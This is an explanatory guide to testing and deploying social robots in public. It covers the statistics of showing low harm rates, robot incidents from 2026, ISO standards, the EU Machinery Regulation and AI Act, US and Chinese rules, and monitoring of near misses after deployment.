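A hundred encounters without harm cannot rule out that a robot harms one person in 34. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 47,400 encounters if one harmful contact occurs during testing, and about 63,000 if two occur. A good robot can also fail the test. If it harms one person per 100,000 encounters, it still has a 26% chance of harming at least one person in 30,000.

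With no harmful contacts in the supervised trial's 500 encounters, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of harmful contact. Counting the six interventions as contacts raises the limit to 2.4%.

A trial sets a much weaker limit on the risk to a small group. If 2% of the people in a trial are children, 30,000 encounters without harm include only 600 with children, so the robot could still harm 1 child in 200. Testing with more adults would reveal little about the risk to children. The team would have to test where there are more children, with their parents' consent and the robot moving at its slowest speed, or keep the robot away from them.

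The formula also assumes that encounters are independent. Ten staff who each meet the robot ten times provide much less evidence than 100 strangers who each meet it once, because someone who has learned to dodge it will dodge it every time. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of encounters by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of encounters per person and *r* is the correlation between one person's encounters. If *m* is 10 and *r* is 0.5, the 100 encounters count as about 18, and the upper limit rises from 3% to roughly 15%.

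Teams can also fool themselves by restarting the count after every accident. A robot that harms 3% of the people it encounters has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 encounters without harming anyone. If the team allows itself ten attempts, the chance that at least one is free of harm is 39%. Restarting is fair only if the team has changed something that plausibly caused the accident, and the team should publish the failed attempts too.

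Strictly, every new policy needs its own count. If a robot has 200 encounters a day and gets a new policy each month, it collects only about 6,000 encounters per policy, which can show at best that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. Results from earlier policies still help if the change was small, but it is hard to say how much.

### When counting takes too long

Even a rate of harm of 1 in 10,000 encounters may be too high. At that rate, 1,000 robots with 200 encounters each per day would harm 20 people a day. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) similarly points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes in 10,000 daily movements.

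A team can show lower rates of harm by testing each layer of protection separately. Suppose harm requires the policy to steer the robot at someone and the safety filter to fail too. About 1,500 failure-free trials of each can show that each fails less than once in 500. If the failures are unrelated, both should happen together less than once in 250,000 encounters. Showing this directly would take 750,000 encounters without harm.

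But if the policy and the filter share a camera, both fail when the camera misses a child, and the combined failure rate could be close to 1 in 500. A separate sensor, such as a bumper that cuts the speed on contact, makes it more reasonable to multiply the two failure rates. So does a test in which someone covers the camera and checks that the robot stops.

Low speed and force make contact less harmful when it does occur. They are usually the better choice for a greeting robot, because people gain little if it reaches them two seconds sooner. A robot carrying an emergency drug might justify more risk.

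### Documented incidents

In the best-known recent accident, a robot kicked a boy in Xinjiang. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) reports that this happened on 1 June 2026, during Children's Day celebrations in a botanical garden in Urumqi. By this account the robot, a Unitree G1, was running a programmed kung-fu routine, and the organisers said the boy did not need hospital treatment. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, relays the parents' complaint that staff were controlling the robot and did not help afterwards. The accounts disagree about whether the programmed routine or the staff caused the kick, but in neither did the robot decide how to respond to the boy.

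According to Lim, another G1 had injured a child in March by swinging its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi. Kowal describes what appears to be the same accident and says the arm hit the child's face without causing serious injury. Lim also mentions a robot that left its track at a robot games event in China and ran into a spectator.

| Incident | What chose the movement | Was a learned social decision involved? |
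|---|---|---|
| Child kicked in Urumqi, June 2026 | a programmed routine or an operator | no |
| Child hit by a dancing robot in Shanxi, March 2026 | apparently a programmed dance | apparently not |
| Spectator hit at robot games in China | not reported | no sign of one |
| Woman knocked down by a delivery robot in Arizona, 2023 | not made public | unknown |
| Visitors hit by robots that had avoided their developers | navigation software that the account does not describe | possibly |

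None of these is a confirmed injury from a learned social decision. That is weak evidence of safety, because few robots yet make such decisions in public and nobody publishes how many encounters they have had. People's exposure to robots is also growing quickly. Rachman and colleagues cite about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and a projected total of around 82,000 for 2026. News outlets also favour accidents with dramatic video. They would probably never report a robot that pestered a hospital visitor or kept offering its hand to someone who had refused.

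The two accidents with children happened less than three months apart, and both involved the same model of robot performing wide movements within reach of a crowd. A barrier would have prevented both, without any advance in machine learning, if it had kept people farther away than the robot's arm or leg can reach plus the distance the robot may travel during the routine.

### Safety standards

Three international standards come closest to covering these robots. All three come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization.

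| Standard | Status | Robots it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition current, revision awaiting approval in June 2026 | service robots in homes, shops and other commercial settings |
| ISO 10218-1 | new edition published in 2025 | industrial robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | committee draft in June 2026 | industrial robots that must balance actively |

ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for a robot in a lobby. Its revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, and excludes medical uses. The Serbian standards body, ISS, says the final draft was registered in July 2025, so approval has been slow. A robot that complied could still ignore a polite refusal, because the standard's stated subject is hazards.

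The other two standards apply to workplaces. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the summary of ISO 10218-1, excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* addresses the risk that a walking robot will fall when it loses power, but only in places that keep the public out or restrict their access. The one standard written specifically for balancing robots therefore doesn't cover a two-legged robot that greets visitors, although ISO 13482 covers the setting where it works.

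In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most focus on physical safety, with less attention to standards, ethics and social effects.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), explains that the new law adds requirements for AI-driven and autonomous machines because the old rules did not cover them adequately.

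Unlike the ISO standards, the regulation addresses some social decisions. Its Annex III, as reproduced by the compliance website Certifico, requires manufacturers to minimise the operator's discomfort and psychological stress. The same part requires machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to respond to people appropriately, in words, gestures or body movements, and to communicate their planned actions to operators. Another part requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact and psychological stress in ways that suit people and machines sharing a space.

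These duties are broad and don't specify a distance, a speed or a test for whether a response is appropriate. Some of them also protect the operator, who runs or maintains the machine, rather than a visitor crossing the lobby. Standards should eventually provide the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *Signed, sealed, delivered* reports that the official request for new machinery standards includes psychological stress and cognitive workload.

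Self-evolving machine-learning systems need an independent assessment before sale if they perform a safety function. An example is a learned filter that decides when the robot must stop. If a fixed formula enforces the robot's distance limit, a learned social policy alone may not trigger the requirement. It is also debatable whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

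The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), matters at several points in a test programme:

- It excludes machines built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A robot that moves from the laboratory to a hospital lobby could lose that exemption.
- It lets exhibitors show a machine that does not comply at a trade fair, if a sign says so. They must still take adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations.
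- It excludes equipment made specifically for amusement parks. A general-purpose humanoid hired for a show is probably not such equipment, although the text does not mention the case.
- It treats a digital change as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it makes new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

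A hospital that retrains its robot to stand closer to patients could become legally responsible for it as the manufacturer, if the change counts as a substantial modification. Regular updates that the manufacturer has planned may not count as one, but its original assessment should then cover the range of behaviour those updates could produce.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act addresses the social side of a robot's behaviour more directly. Its bans on harmful manipulation and some emotion recognition have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

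The manipulation ban covers techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban protects people whose age, disability or social situation makes them easier to exploit. A companion robot that talked a lonely person into spending their savings could break these rules. One that made a visitor feel guilty for leaving probably would not, because the harm is too small. Both bans depend on what the robot does and what effects it has, so rewarding a robot for engagement is legal in itself.

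The European Commission's *AI Act* lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools among the prohibited practices. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A hospital robot that estimates from visitors' faces whether they are comfortable may fall outside the ban, but it could break the law by doing the same to the receptionist. Since both pass the same camera, the software would have to exclude staff or not read emotions at all. The safety exception might allow a robot to detect fear so that it can stop, but it would be a weak justification for using smiles as a reward.

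Where emotion recognition is legal, operators have had to tell people about it since August 2026. The EU AI Act also classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to postponing those duties on 29 June 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, had appeared, so a team designing a robot now has little official detail to work from.

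### Rules in the United States and China

The United States has no general federal law on how robots should behave towards the public. Employers must protect workers from serious hazards, and makers of consumer products must report defects that could cause substantial injury. Neither rule would apply to a robot that merely ignores a refusal, because both concern injury. UL 3300, a voluntary standard for service and entertainment robots, also deals mainly with physical hazards. The newest American robot standard is for factories. It sets duties for companies that use industrial mobile robots and completes a series that began with manufacturers, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

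China combines industrial standards with rules on AI services. In early 2026 a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts, but the framework is a plan for writing standards and doesn't provide a test that a robot can pass. Rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed in December 2025 deal more directly with social behaviour. They would require AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally to give people an easy way to leave, and would forbid providers to obstruct people who try. A companion robot that kept talking after a goodbye could violate such a rule even if it injured no one.

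### Monitoring after deployment

Harmful contacts are too rare to serve as a warning. If they happen in 1 encounter in 10,000, a robot with 6,000 encounters a month would cause 0.6 a month on average, and nobody would notice if that doubled to 1.2. Near misses are more useful because there are more of them. Suppose the robot comes within half a second of a collision in 1 encounter in 200, or 30 times a month. If the team investigates whenever the monthly count reaches 42, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of months but will catch a doubling of the rate more than 99% of the time.

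Near misses are still a proxy for harm, so a new policy could have fewer of them and hurt more people, for instance by reaching for hands more often at low speed. For each kind of harm, the team should check near misses of the same kind, such as a grip that lasted longer than the person wanted.

The robot's own log omits near misses with people the robot failed to detect. Staff should therefore also review a random sample of encounters filmed by a camera that the robot does not use, and delete the video afterwards. If the robot ignores a refusal in 1% of encounters, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Visitors also need a simple way to complain to a person, and the team should record complaints even when the log shows nothing unusual.

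Francis and colleagues note that people who grow used to a robot may accept riskier behaviour from it, so it can drive faster and come closer without complaints. Regular visitors' reactions then make the robot look safe while newcomers are still at risk. The team should ask a sample of people whether they have met the robot before, and report results for first encounters separately.

Someone at the site must have the authority to switch the robot off without asking the manufacturer. After an injury, that person should stop the robot and keep its logs, and the team should switch off every other robot with the same policy until it knows the cause. If the policy caused the injury, the corrected version should go through all the test stages again. For a smaller problem, such as a rise in withdrawals, the team can restore the previous version and investigate while it runs.
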